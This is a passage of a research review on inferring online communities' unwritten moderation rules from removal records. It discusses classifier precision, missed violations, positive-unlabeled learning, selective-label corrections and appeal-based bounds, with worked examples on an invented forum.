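This fall doesn't show up in some measures. Zhan and colleagues also tested their models with removals making up 10%, 5% and 1% of the comments, and reported AUROC. Across r/changemyview and r/AskReddit, the small model's average stayed between 0.78 and 0.79. AUROC compares comments in pairs, so it doesn't depend on how common removals are. But a moderator who has to read everything the classifier flags would notice the difference, because more of the flagged comments would be false alarms when removals are rare.

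Majumdar and colleagues' results show the same effect with real posts. GPT-5.6's precision was 87% on posts that Bluesky had labelled, most of which were unsafe, but 31% on a random sample, where only 27 posts in 1,000 were unsafe. Gemini 3.5's precision fell from 88% to 55%. The random-sample figures are rough because so few of the posts were unsafe, but the fall is far too large to be due to chance.

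Those researchers had read every post, so a false alarm in their test was a post they considered safe. When the only labels are moderators' decisions, a false alarm may be a violation that the moderators missed. Suppose the classifier on the invented forum also flags 80% of the 4,500 missed violations, or 3,600 comments. It has flagged 400 of the 500 violations that moderators removed, so 4,000 of its 20,360 flagged comments break the rule. Its true precision is about 20%, more than eight times the measured figure.

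This assumes that missed violations look like the ones moderators caught, and some evidence suggests that many do. Majumdar and colleagues also reviewed the 1,000 unlabelled posts most similar to a set of labelled ones and judged 34.6% of them unsafe. A classifier's apparent false alarms will tend to be posts like these, among which missed violations are most concentrated.

Zhan and colleagues read their models' mistakes on r/changemyview and found that the models had flagged retained comments, such as "!delta rip", that were nearly identical to removed comments in the training data. They concluded that the moderators had perhaps missed these comments. The moderators may also have seen the comments and let them stand, since Koshy and colleagues found that the subreddit's moderators enforced the rule on joke deltas loosely. The record of removals can't show which explanation is right.

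Missed violations also limit how well someone who knows the rule can score. A classifier that flagged exactly the 5,000 comments that break the invented forum's rule would have a measured precision of 10%, because moderators removed only 500 of them. In a balanced test, it would agree with the moderators on 83% of removed comments and 95% of retained ones, for an accuracy of 89%. To do better, a classifier would also have to predict the moderators' oversights and mistakes.

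Predicting which posts moderators remove might not be very difficult. If a keyword filter removes many of them, a classifier can learn the keyword and reproduce the filter's errors. Goyal and colleagues note that errors and inconsistencies in moderators' labels may make a model look better or worse than it is.

### Predicting removals without knowing the rule

The enforced rule is the pattern in moderators' decisions, so a classifier that predicts new decisions well must have learned something about that rule. But it may have learned only what the community has in common with many others. The success of borrowed models and GPT-5.2's better performance on civility than on relevance both suggest this. A model that flags insults everywhere will predict many removals correctly in most subreddits but fail on r/RoastMe, where members post photographs of themselves for others to insult.

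Dong, She and colleagues (2026), in *GMP*, tested whether models can set such habits aside. They wrote rules for four invented settings, each forbidding listed behaviours and allowing everything else. For example, the rules for shopping reviews forbade all insults, while the rules for a live esports chat forbade only insults about gender. More than 20 language models judged 2,000 texts under these rules. The models often failed to change their judgements when the rules changed, especially when a rule allowed something they would normally treat as harmful.

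The correct answers in that test came mostly from a committee of three language models, with people settling the disagreements, so some of the answers may reflect the same habits. The design is still a good way to test whether a model has learned a local rule. Researchers could run a similar test on real decisions by choosing comments that one community removes and another keeps, or that moderators began to allow after a policy change. A model that relied on general standards would get about half of these wrong.

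A low score doesn't show that a classifier has failed to learn the rule, either. Moderators may remove a post because its author has too little karma, which isn't in the text, and they disagree with each other about some comments, such as some in Alipour and colleagues' logs. The 60% on r/AskReddit could mean that the small models missed a clear rule or that there wasn't one.

A classifier that had learned the rule perfectly would still be of limited use to a newcomer. They could submit drafts and see which ones it flagged, but the rule would be spread across billions of numbers that nobody can interpret.

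## Stating the enforced rules in words

When a rule is stated in words, such as "no jokes about other members' spelling", newcomers can follow it and members who dislike it can argue against it. But some rules are easier to state than others. Spangher and colleagues draw on a distinction between thin rules, which someone can write out in full like a recipe, and thick rules, which people learn to interpret through apprenticeship. A ban on links is a thin rule, while "be civil" is thick because most of its meaning comes from moderators' decisions.

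### Reading what many classifiers would remove

The first large attempt to find Reddit's unwritten rules was the 2018 study by Chandrasekharan and colleagues. It produced the eight norms that Park and colleagues later used to estimate missed violations. Starting from the comments that moderators removed in 2016 and 2017, the researchers took these steps:

1. They trained a classifier for each of 100 subreddits, using its removed comments and an equal number of surviving ones.
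2. They ran every classifier on all 2.8 million removed comments, whichever subreddit each came from, to predict whether that classifier's own moderators would have removed it.
3. They grouped subreddits whose classifiers gave similar answers. This produced six groups of between three and 43 subreddits, and four subreddits that each stood alone.
4. They picked out the most telling comments. For Reddit as a whole, these were comments that at least 96 of the 100 classifiers would remove. For each group, they were the top 1% when ranked by how much more often classifiers inside the group would remove them than classifiers outside it.
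5. They sorted each set of comments into ten topics with a topic model, a program that finds words that tend to occur together.
6. Three people read ten typical comments from each topic, wrote a line or two about the norm the comments seemed to break, and then settled their disagreements.

Without the classifiers, a program would have grouped the comments mostly by subject, and r/nba's removed comments would have formed a group about basketball. Running all the classifiers on the same comment gives a rough idea of what 100 moderator teams would do with it.

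The researchers found norms at three levels. Eight "macro" norms applied almost everywhere, including those against personal attacks, racist or homophobic abuse, pornographic links and criticism of moderators. Another 21 "meso" norms were common to some groups of subreddits. For example, a group of 22 that included r/science and r/AskHistorians removed jokes and personal reactions, and a group of 18 removed comments that only said thank you, a norm newcomers would be unlikely to guess. The remaining 15 "micro" norms belonged to single communities, such as r/askscience's norm against theories based on high-school science. Many of the norms did not appear in any published rules.

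The macro norms are the most convincing. Chandrasekharan and Gilbert found the same eight norms when they lowered the threshold from 96 classifiers to 85, so the list doesn't depend on the exact threshold. This was not an independent replication, however.

The local norms are less reliable. A micro norm rests on one classifier disagreeing with the other 99, and we would expect the most extreme disagreements to include that classifier's mistakes. The norms for r/AskReddit include one against references to history and another against references to films and television. Zhan and colleagues' models did little better than guessing on this subreddit, so its classifier may have disagreed with the others because it had learned little. The subreddit's moderators may never have seen the comments that define its norms, since those could have come from any of the 100 subreddits.

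The human readers were another source of uncertainty. They saw comments without the surrounding conversation and could not name a norm for 32 of the 100 topics. For a group of 43 subreddits, they named a norm against "excessive hedging", and their example was a mild remark that someone might have meant something else. Moderators probably removed it for another reason, perhaps that it was part of an argument the readers couldn't see.

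Chandrasekharan and colleagues acknowledge that their method also misses norms that nobody breaks, such as a norm against television spoilers in a subreddit where nobody has ever posted one.

### Scoring phrases

Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding the Rule Book*, objected that the earlier work had not tested whether the norms it identified predicted what moderators remove. They instead described each subreddit's rules with a table of phrases, scoring each phrase by how strongly it suggests removal.

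An ordinary classifier gives one answer for a whole comment, so it is hard to tell which words mattered. When Kim and colleagues train their model, a program cuts a random stretch out of each comment. The model scores the stretch and the remainder separately, then adds the two scores to make its prediction. Training adjusts both scores whenever the prediction is wrong, so each score has to be meaningful on its own.

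In effect, each score is the logarithm of the odds of removal. If the two parts score *a* and *b*, the predicted probability of removal is

1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *b*)).

Suppose that in the comment "You asked a stupid question", "stupid" scores 2 and the rest scores −0.5. The total is 1.5, which gives a probability of 82%. After training, the researchers can enter "stupid" by itself and get a probability of 88%.

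Researchers trained one model per subreddit on the comments removed in 2016–17 and an equal number that moderators left up, then scored phrases of up to nine words. "Russian" scored 0.96 in r/politics, compared with an average of 0.56, because members there used the word to accuse each other of being Russian spies.

To find out how much the phrases capture, the researchers tested several models on 100 comments from each of 97 subreddits. Their main measure was **F1**, which combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*):

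F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high. But when half the comments were removed, a program that always answers "removed" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67.

| Model | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, an older language model, tuned on each subreddit | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Two-part model, reading the whole comment in two pieces | 0.80 | 0.89 |
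| Two-part model, averaging its scores for three-word phrases | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| ChatGPT, given the subreddit's name | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| ChatGPT, given the name and the written rules | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Always answering "removed" | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The short phrases and both versions of ChatGPT scored barely higher on F1 than always answering "removed", but their AUROC scores differed clearly. The phrases ranked a removed comment above a surviving one 83% of the time, so they contain much of what BERT learned. Their F1 is probably low because the cut-off between "removed" and "kept" was in the wrong place.

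The written rules did not help ChatGPT on average. Kim and colleagues suggest that it already recognised common violations such as hate speech, and that the official rules don't show how moderators apply the more specific ones. However, the task also changed between the two prompts. With only the name, ChatGPT had to predict whether moderators would delete the comment, but with the rules it had to classify the comment as prohibited or not, and moderators leave up many prohibited comments.

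The rules did help in some communities. On r/fantasyfootball, where people discuss imaginary teams of real players, the rules raised ChatGPT's F1 from 0.32 to 0.48. BERT scored 0.82 there, and the phrase scores suggest why. Phrases that members use to ask which players to pick, such as "thinking about starting" and "should I use", scored unusually high. A published rule forbids separate threads about a member's own team, but the researchers couldn't confirm that the removed comments broke it because their data didn't show which threads the comments came from.

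On r/Games, the names of games and companies scored high. Kim and colleagues read some of the comments and found that moderators had often removed criticism of the companies. But timing might explain part of the result. The removed comments date from May 2016 to March 2017, while the surviving comments come only from October and November 2016. A game released in February 2017 would appear in many more removed comments than surviving ones, so its name would score high even if no rule applied to it.

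Phrase scores can also add detail that a newcomer could not learn from a vague rule such as "be civil." Kim and colleagues grouped phrases whose scores rose and fell together across subreddits, and nine of the groups were forms of personal attack. Direct insults to someone's intelligence had an average score of 0.84, while intrusive advice scored 0.57. One subreddit scored much lower than the others on intrusive advice, possibly because its members go there for advice.

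### A rule against "mod", or a faulty classifier?

The word "mod", short for moderator, scored above 0.9 in 12 subreddits. To test whether the word alone triggered the classifiers, Kim and colleagues had ChatGPT and Claude write 50 comments that mentioned a mod without criticising one. Sixteen of the 60 classifiers they tested flagged all 50.

This might reveal a rule against discussing moderators at all, or it might be a fault in the classifier. If most of the comments that mention mods in the training data are abusive, a classifier can do well by flagging the word "mods" without learning to recognise abuse.

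The researchers then looked at real comments and found that in 16% of subreddits, moderators had removed more than 90% of the comments in the data that contained "mod". They took this as support for the first explanation. But their data had equal numbers of removed and surviving comments, and they note that moderators typically remove only about 5%. At that rate, each surviving comment in the data represents 19. If 90 of 100 comments containing "mod" had been removed, the other ten would represent 190 survivors, and the real removal rate would be 90 out of 280, or 32%.

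That is still over six times the typical rate. Moderators may forbid the subject and catch a third of the cases, or they may allow neutral mentions and remove most of the hostile ones. The removal rate for neutral mentions alone would help distinguish these explanations, but Kim and colleagues did not report it. Their test is therefore good evidence that some classifiers react to the word, but only weak evidence that moderators do.

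*UNMASK* (2026) describes a way to screen for this kind of fault using real data. Here, that would mean checking whether the classifier flags surviving comments that contain "mod" more often than those without the word. If so, the classifier is probably relying on the word. If moderators miss many violations, someone would also have to read the flagged comments, because some may be abuse they overlooked.

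### Having a language model propose the rule

A reader has to work out the rule behind a table of phrases, but a language model can write the rule out. Similar cases with different outcomes give it more evidence. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) gives a model a group of related cases with the correct answers and asks it why the rule exists, what makes one case count as X and another as Y, and when the rule might not apply. The last question is useful because moderators' unwritten exceptions are often what a newcomer most needs to know.

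In *CHAIRO*, Mou and Wu (2026) built a moderation system around this idea. They first trained a small language model on labelled posts, each paired with the most similar other labelled posts, so it learned to generate comparable cases itself. A larger model then compared each post with these cases and wrote a rule. Finally, they trained the small model again on examples containing the rule, the comparable cases, the reasoning and the verdict. For a new post, it writes all four in that order.

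The system had an average F1 of 89.2 out of 100. A version whose rules came from single posts, without comparable cases, scored 84.7, and one trained without rules scored 83.9. Writing a rule from one post therefore helped very little, and most of the gain came with the comparisons. When random cases replaced the similar ones used in training, the score fell to 86.9.

Three annotators with moderation experience judged 100 pairs of rules without knowing which method had produced each one. They preferred the rules based on comparisons in 85% of pairs. Mou and Wu also gave the comparison-based rules to a different language model, and its F1 rose from 74.3 to 88.7. Rules written from single posts raised it only to 75.1.

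That second result is limited evidence because the system writes a new rule for every post, and the rule can contain the answer. One post in the paper claimed that discriminating against people with low exam scores doesn't count as discrimination. The "rule" for it said that this example indirectly constitutes discrimination against a specific group. Any model can get the label from that rule, even if the rule would be useless for the next post. The categories were also broad, such as pornography, violence and gambling, so the study doesn't show that the method can find one community's local norms.

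### What a written rule leaves out

Even an accurate rule may not be enough to moderate with. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue against simply putting a community's rules in a model's instructions and relying on it to moderate. Such instructions don't reliably control the model, because the developer's instructions take priority over the community's and people can write posts designed to manipulate the model.

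Better models might reduce these problems, but Neumann and colleagues also worry about models taking over from volunteer moderators, who learn about their community by discussing borderline cases, hearing appeals and adjusting as norms change. The moderators might lose that expertise and start rewording their rules to suit the model. The paper, which is an argument and reports no experiment, recommends that models only assist human decisions.

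Some experiments support the narrower point that a rule's wording leaves out information found in past cases. Lu and colleagues gave a language model their platform's written policy and asked it to sort posts into four levels of risk. Its precision averaged about 50%, compared with 85% for their own system, which sorted each post by a vote among similar past cases. After a policy change added new exemptions, the figures were 46% and 83%. The voting system had an advantage because experts had labelled its cases and relabelled them after the change, but those labels supplied the information that the written policy lacked.

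Mazzoni and Failla compared written rules with past cases more directly. With only Facebook's written hate-speech policies, the model Jev gave exactly the right answer 29% of the time. Adding five similar cases raised this to 52%. In six large Reddit communities, Jev was right 72.5% of the time when it had only past cases and could choose only rules that those cases had broken. When the text of those rules was added, it was right 71.1% of the time. On Bluesky, however, Majumdar and colleagues found that a written policy worked as well as past cases. The value of cases therefore probably depends on how completely the policy describes what moderators do.

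An inferred rule has the same weakness as a published one, and it can also go out of date without anyone noticing. It is safer to publish it with a few examples of what moderators removed and what they left, along with the dates of the decisions it was inferred from.

### Checking a proposed rule

A proposed rule should predict decisions that its author hasn't seen, and its predictions should stay accurate when someone changes one feature of a comment at a time. Moderators should also recognise the rule as theirs. None of the three main studies tested its stated rules in all three ways.

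| Study | Predicting new decisions | Changing one feature | Recognition by moderators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandrasekharan and colleagues | For the classifiers only, not the worded norms | No | No |
| Kim and colleagues | Yes | Partly, for "mod", and only on classifiers | No |
| Mou and Wu | Yes, but a rule may contain the verdict | No | Experienced annotators compared rules from two methods |

Researchers can test how well a rule predicts moderators' decisions by giving it to a person or a model that knows nothing else about the community's decisions. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) does something similar with people's choices between pairs of texts. A language model proposes principles that might explain the choices, a program groups similar principles, and the method keeps only those that help a model reproduce the original choices. Because each principle has to work for many cases,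 it can't pass the test by containing the answer to one of them. Testing on later decisions would be stricter.

It is better to test a rule by comparing removal rates for comments that it covers and comments that it doesn't, because accuracy is as misleading here as it is for classifiers. Suppose 400 of the invented forum's comments are jokes about spelling, which its rules forbid, and moderators removed 40 of them. They also removed 560 of the other 99,600 comments. The jokes were about 18 times as likely to be removed (10% compared with 0.56%), which is strong evidence for a rule. But someone who used the rule to predict removals would make 920 errors, wrongly predicting the removal of 360 jokes and missing 560 other removals. Someone who predicted no removals would make only 600 errors.

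The rule should also predict removals better than common sense would. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) had a language model draft moderation policies from web searches, without using past decisions. In several areas, these drafts were competitive with expert-written policy sections. If a rule inferred from a forum's removals predicts no better than such a generic draft, it probably describes what most forums forbid.

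A badly stated rule can still produce good predictions. *From Reasoning to Learning* (2025), a survey of how language models form hypotheses, warns that a correct prediction doesn't prove the model had the right hypothesis, and that natural language is ambiguous. Some benchmarks compare a proposed rule with one written by an expert, but an unwritten rule has no official version to use in that comparison.

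Changing one feature of a removed comment at a time can show that a proposed rule names the wrong feature. Suppose moderators removed "Learn to spell, idiot." A researcher could delete "idiot", or keep it and criticize the person's taste in music instead of their spelling. If moderators would remove the second version but not the first, they object to the insult, and "no jokes about spelling" is the wrong rule. Past decisions can sometimes provide near-identical pairs, but they don't cover the edited comments. A moderator has to judge those, because a classifier's answer shows only what the classifier has learned.

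Moderators can also say whether they recognise the rule, but their answer isn't decisive, because people's stated rules often differ from the ones they act on. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) argues that experts struggle to put much of their knowledge into words, while language models can infer some of it from their decisions. A moderator might therefore reject an accurate rule, or accept "be civil" because nobody would disagree with it. Asking them to apply the rule to new comments would be more informative than asking whether it sounds right.

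It also matters which moderators the researchers ask. Moderation teams often agree on rules together but enforce them separately. *Venire* (2024), which describes a tool for sending difficult cases to a panel, warns that members of the same team may apply a rule inconsistently. If only half the team recognises a proposed rule, it may accurately describe what those who recognise it enforce.

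## Correcting for violations nobody caught

Suppose a researcher suspects that the invented forum's moderators forbid some kinds of sarcasm. The moderators have removed 40 of the forum's 2,000 sarcastic comments, or 2%. The other 1,960 include both comments the moderators would allow and violations they missed. A newcomer who imitates these remaining comments will rarely break the rule if nearly all of them are allowed, but will often break it if a third are violations.

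To estimate missed violations, a researcher has to supplement the record of removals with either an assumption about how moderators work or new information about the surviving comments.

### Dividing by recall

**Positive-unlabeled learning** means training on confirmed examples of one class and unlabeled examples that may or may not belong to it. In *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Bekker and Davis (2020) give the example of medical records, which list the diseases doctors have diagnosed. A patient with no diagnosis of diabetes may still have it. On a forum, removed comments are like the diagnosed patients, and surviving comments are like the undiagnosed ones.

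Moderators correctly remove a comment only if it breaks the rule and they catch it. If they never remove a comment wrongly, then for any kind of comment

chance of removal = chance of violation × chance that moderators catch a violation.

If they are equally likely to catch every violation, the last of these is simply their recall, so

chance of violation = chance of removal / recall.

In the invented forum, recall is 0.1, meaning moderators remove a tenth of the comments that break the rule. They removed 2% of sarcastic comments, so an estimated 20%, or 400, break the rule.

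Bekker and Davis call the assumption of equal chances "selected completely at random". It is popular because people can train an ordinary classifier to tell removed comments from surviving ones, then divide its predictions by recall. Even without knowing recall, they can rank comments by how likely they are to break the rules, because dividing every prediction by the same number doesn't change the order.

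The classifier's predictions have to match the forum's real removal rates before they are corrected for uncaught violations. On the invented forum, a classifier trained on equal numbers of removed and surviving comments would predict about a 77% chance of removal for a comment whose real chance is 2%. Dividing that prediction by 0.1 would give 770%, which is impossible for a probability.

Some newer methods build the correction into the training. Suppose the word "idiot" appears in 1,000 of the forum's comments and in 12% of the 500 correctly removed ones. If those 500 are typical of all 5,000 violations, then 12% of the violations, or 600 comments, contain the word, and the other 400 comments with "idiot" comply. Dividing by recall gives the same answer, since moderators removed 60 of the 1,000 comments, or 6%, and 6% divided by 0.1 is 60%.

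A neural network can memorise the confirmed examples, and the subtraction may then give a negative estimate of its error on compliant comments. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2020) prevents this by penalising the network during training whenever the estimate is negative.

All of these estimates need recall or, equivalently, the total number of violations. The removal record contains neither. Borrowing a recall figure from elsewhere is risky because measured recall has ranged from about 5% on large subreddits to 22% on Bluesky. The estimated share of sarcastic comments that break the rules would be 40% with the first figure and 9% with the second.

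Wrongful removals need a further correction. If moderators wrongly remove a share *w* of compliant comments, then

chance of violation = (chance of removal − *w*) / (recall − *w*).

On the invented forum, *w* is about 0.1%, so the estimate for sarcasm falls only from 20% to 19%. The correction matters more for kinds of comment that moderators rarely remove. If they removed 0.1% of thank-you comments, the simple formula would imply that 1% of them break a rule, but all of those removals could be wrongful.

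### Why blatant violations break the correction

Moderators are more likely to catch some violations than others. Members report a blatant insult sooner than a veiled one, and a filter can match a slur but not a contemptuous tone. Sarcasm might be harder to catch than the average violation because its author can deny meaning it, or easier because its target is likely to complain. The corrected estimate depends heavily on which is true.

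| Share of violating sarcasm that moderators catch | Estimated share of sarcastic comments that violate |
|---|---|
| 40% | 5% |
| 10% (the forum's average) | 20% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 2% | 100% |

Dividing by average recall gives figures that are too high for blatant violations. If moderators removed 30% of comments containing a certain slur, the formula would imply that 300% of them break the rule. That result is impossible, which shows that the assumption is wrong, but an estimate of 20% for sarcasm would look reasonable even if it were wrong.

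Bekker and Davis describe a weaker assumption, that moderators are less likely to remove violations that resemble acceptable comments. If that holds, the predictions are too low for borderline comments but still rank all comments in the right order. A researcher can also treat surviving comments as acceptable if their predicted chance of removal is lower than that of every removed comment. But a single wrongful removal of a harmless comment could set this cut-off so low that hardly any surviving comments qualify.

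Even the weaker assumption may fail on a forum, because a violation can clearly break a rule and still be hard for software to recognise. Park and colleagues found that moderators of large subreddits removed about 35% of pornographic links but only 4% of misogynistic or vulgar slurs. Suppose moderators with those catch rates removed 3% of comments with links to adult sites and 3% of comments with crude language about women. About 9% of the comments with links would then be violations, compared with 75% of the crude comments, but a classifier trained on removals would rank the two kinds equally.

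The remedy is to divide the number of removed comments of each kind by the catch rate for that kind. According to Bekker and Davis, this works if someone understands how the examples were labeled, and otherwise requires further assumptions. A researcher could find out which rules a forum has automated and estimate their catch rates separately, but would still have to guess how often moderators notice violations of the other rules.

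Members also change their behaviour to avoid removal. Hammoudeh and Lowd study this problem through the example of spammers, who adapt quickly to get past filters, so last year's confirmed spam may look nothing like this year's. They point out that learning is impossible in such cases without some further assumption, and they assume that the harmless examples stay the same.

Their two-step method would work like this on a forum:

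1. Use last year's removed comments to estimate how likely each of last year's surviving comments is to be acceptable.
2. Compare the probably acceptable comments with all of this year's comments. Anything that has become more common must be a new kind of violation.

The second step would count harmless comments on a new topic as violations, such as ordinary comments about candidates if the forum started discussing an election. The first step assumes that last year's removals were typical of last year's violations, so the method can correct for violations that change over time but not for ones that moderators have always overlooked.

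### Learning from the comments moderators examined

If a public log records approvals, a researcher could learn from only the comments that moderators examined, since each of those has a verdict. But most of them looked suspicious to begin with, so what the researcher learns may not apply to the comments that no moderator examined.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes this difficulty in bail decisions. We learn whether a defendant fails to return to court only if a judge releases them. Judges release the defendants they trust, so a program trained on those defendants may be wrong about the ones judges detained. Data has **selective labels** when an earlier decision-maker's choices determine which cases have known outcomes.

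The same thing happens when software chooses which posts humans will review. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, model a platform where reviewers' verdicts help train the program that selects posts for review. Posts the program doesn't select never get a verdict, so if it wrongly treats some kind of insult as harmless, it may never receive the examples that would correct the mistake.

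### Using differences between moderators

Lakkaraju and colleagues' solution, called contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. It starts with the defendants the most lenient judge released, because their outcomes are known. A program selects which of them it would have detained, until the share of defendants detained matches a stricter judge's. The researchers can then compare how many of the remaining defendants and how many of those released by the stricter judge failed to return to court.

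*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) formalizes this idea by treating the assignment of cases to decision-makers as a natural experiment. Suppose a quick moderator and a thorough one are each responsible for 1,000 sarcastic comments, and chance alone determines which of them is on duty when each comment appears.

| Moderator | Comments | Examined | Removed | Approved |
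|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Thorough | 1,000 | 80 | 30 | 50 |

Because the comments were divided at random, the two groups should contain about the same share of violations. The thorough moderator examined 60 more comments and found 20 more violations. With two decision-makers, Chen and colleagues' formula simplifies to dividing the 20 extra violations by the 60 extra comments. This gives an estimate that 33% of all sarcastic comments break the rule.

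The 33% estimate is correct only if the thorough moderator's extra effort is unrelated to how likely a comment is to break the rule. In practice, people look at the most suspicious comments first. Half of the comments the quick moderator examined were violations, compared with a third of the extra ones the thorough moderator examined. The share is probably even smaller among comments neither would have examined, so 33% is probably too high. Chen and colleagues call the assumptions behind an exact answer overly strong.

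The method also needs posts to be assigned to moderators almost at random, which is rare on a volunteer forum. Moderators choose when to log in and which threads to read, so one who enjoys arguments will see more sarcasm than one who looks after the weekly recipe thread. A company that randomly assigns posts from its review queue to reviewers would come closer, but only for the posts in that queue. A post that nobody flags never reaches a reviewer, so we can't learn anything about it by comparing reviewers.

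Another problem is that whether a comment breaks the enforced rule depends partly on the moderator's opinion, whereas in bail decisions, whether a defendant returns to court doesn't depend on the judge's. The thorough moderator may have removed 20 more comments because they examined more, or because they dislike sarcasm. The ChangeMyView moderators who relabelled old comments showed that such differences in judgement can be large. A researcher could check for them by having both moderators judge the same comments.

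Researchers are still improving these methods. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) discusses new techniques for evaluating AI systems with selective labels, which their developers demonstrated in criminal justice.

### Using cases on which moderators agree

Other researchers use agreement between experts instead of their differences. A standard way to correct a skewed sample is to give more weight to under-represented kinds of case. This fails when some kinds are missing altogether, because there are no cases to weight. In New Hampshire, for example, a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so nobody can observe what such defendants would do if released.

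In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) fill in missing labels with the experts' judgement. They train a model to predict the experts' decisions. Where the model gives less than a 5% chance of the decision that would reveal the true answer, they assume the experts are right and use the experts' prediction as the label.

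They tested this on 83,311 referrals to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County. Call workers decide which referrals to investigate, and the outcome of interest is whether a child is later placed outside the home. On the real data, the method made no difference to overall performance, probably because there were only a few referrals that the model could confidently predict workers would dismiss. The method helped on partly simulated data, but the researchers had designed that data so that the confidently predicted dismissals were correct.

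Hotline workers decide about every call, but moderators never see most comments. If a researcher applied the method to a forum without accounting for this, it would treat unseen comments as ones moderators had agreed to leave up. Moderators remove only 2% of sarcastic comments, which is below the 5% threshold, so the method would label all the remaining ones acceptable. The researcher should therefore measure agreement only among comments that moderators examined.

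Usually only one moderator judges each comment, so agreement between moderators is hard to observe directly. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) infers agreement by training a model to predict experts' decisions, then measuring how much each expert's past decisions influence a given prediction. If a prediction is confident and many experts' decisions contribute to that confidence, the experts probably agree. On a forum, this check could expose a rule that rests on a single source. For example, a confident prediction that moderators will remove comments containing "entrenched" would turn out to depend entirely on AutoModerator.

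The 2021 paper warns that experts may agree because they share a mistake or a bias, and that the data alone can't rule this out. How much this matters depends on what the researcher wants to know. If every moderator removes criticism of a game company, that is part of the enforced rule, even if the bias is indefensible, but the researcher would be wrong to present it as the stated rule or as what members want.

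### What the record guarantees

A researcher who doesn't trust any of these assumptions can instead work out the full range of answers that the record allows. If none of the surviving sarcastic comments break the rule, the violating share is 2%. If all of them do, it is 100%. Without assumptions about the surviving comments, it could be anything in between. (If some of the removals were wrong, it could also be below 2%.)

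Approvals narrow the range a little. The two moderators approved 60 of the 2,000 comments, so if those verdicts were correct, at most 97% of the comments are violations. Of the thorough moderator's 1,000 comments, between 30 and 950 are violations. Because comments were assigned at random, the other moderator's should be similar, which narrows the range for all sarcastic comments slightly more, to between 3% and 95%, leaving aside sampling error. Chen and colleagues derive ranges of this kind, extending earlier work by the economist Charles Manski. Their ranges don't require the assumption that produced the doubtful 33%, but 3% to 95% is far too wide to help a newcomer.

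Complaints from members provide further limits. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), who all work at Meta, show how a platform can use appeals and reports to check its own claims. The paper is theoretical and includes no evaluation on real records.

When a platform grants an appeal, it concedes that it removed something its policy allowed. The number of successful appeals is therefore a lower bound on wrongful removals. Suppose a platform makes a million removals and promises that at most 3% will be wrong. If it reverses 47,000 of them on appeal, at least 4.7% were wrong, which is more than it promised.

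Some reversals aren't admissions of a mistake. The platform may have restored a post out of goodwill, after a policy change, or because the poster supplied new evidence. But the conclusion would hold unless more than 36.2% of the 47,000 reversals were of this kind, which would leave 30,000 or fewer real mistakes.

People who appeal aren't typical of everyone whose posts a platform removes, so appeals are a poor way to estimate the total number of mistakes. They still give a lower bound, because mistaken removals that nobody appeals can only add to the total. For the same reason, the platform doesn't have to wait for every appeal. If it will eventually make 47,000 reversals, the count will pass 30,000 after about 64% of those reversals.

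Confirmed reports similarly give a minimum number of missed violations, because each one is a post that the platform left up and later agreed had broken the rule all along. Suppose the platform in the example confirms 140,000 such posts. Even if all 1,000,000 removals were correct, it caught only 1,000,000 of at least 1,140,000 violations, so its recall is at most 87.7%. Subtracting the 47,000 wrongful removals from both numbers lowers the limit to 87.2%.

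This calculation has to include every removal of a violating post. If a separate spam system had correctly removed another million posts of the same kind, the true limit would be about 93%. Agarwal and colleagues consider this requirement the main weakness of the limit on recall, because large platforms often have several systems that remove posts.

These bounds can show that moderation is worse than a platform claims, but not that it is good. Suppose the invented forum's moderators reverse 30 of their 600 removals and confirm late reports of 200 missed violations. Their recall is then at most 570 out of 770, or 74%. Their actual recall is 10%, so this bound is not very informative. A platform can also make itself look better by granting fewer appeals.

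Comparing two lists of mistakes can give too low an estimate of the total. The method resembles how ecologists estimate a population by catching animals twice and counting how many they catch both times. Suppose a forum has made 100 wrongful removals, of which an audit finds 30 and appeals find 20, with 15 on both lists. Half the mistakes found in the audit were also found through appeals, so the 20 found through appeals would be taken as half of the total, giving an estimate of 40. The estimate is too low because obvious mistakes tend to end up on both lists and subtle ones on neither, which makes the overlap misleadingly large. Agarwal and colleagues reject the method for this reason.

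Their method could apply to plenty of records. They cite European Commission figures showing that people contested about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' complaint systems in two years, and that platforms reversed about 30% of those decisions. Those totals combine many platforms and kinds of rule, so nobody can use them to test any one platform's claims. The Digital Services Act also doesn't require platforms to set a target in advance, so outsiders have no target to check the results against.

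Individual cases may be more useful than the totals for inferring a rule. A reversed removal shows something the moderators allow on reflection, and a confirmed report shows something they forbid but overlooked. Two hundred confirmed reports would give the researcher that many correctly labelled violations, all of which would otherwise have counted as acceptable comments.

### Auditing the surviving comments

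The most direct way to estimate how many surviving comments break the rule is to read some of them. Suppose people judge a random sample of 200 of the 1,960 surviving sarcastic comments and find that 30, or 15%, break the rule. At that rate, about 294 of the survivors are missed violations. Adding the 40 removed comments brings the total to about 334 violations among the 2,000 comments, or 17%.

Another random draw would have given a somewhat different answer, so the true share is probably between about 12% and 22%. The result also shows that moderators catch about 12% of violating sarcasm (40 out of 334), close to the forum's average. Dividing by average recall would have given a fairly good answer here, but the researcher could not have known that without the audit.

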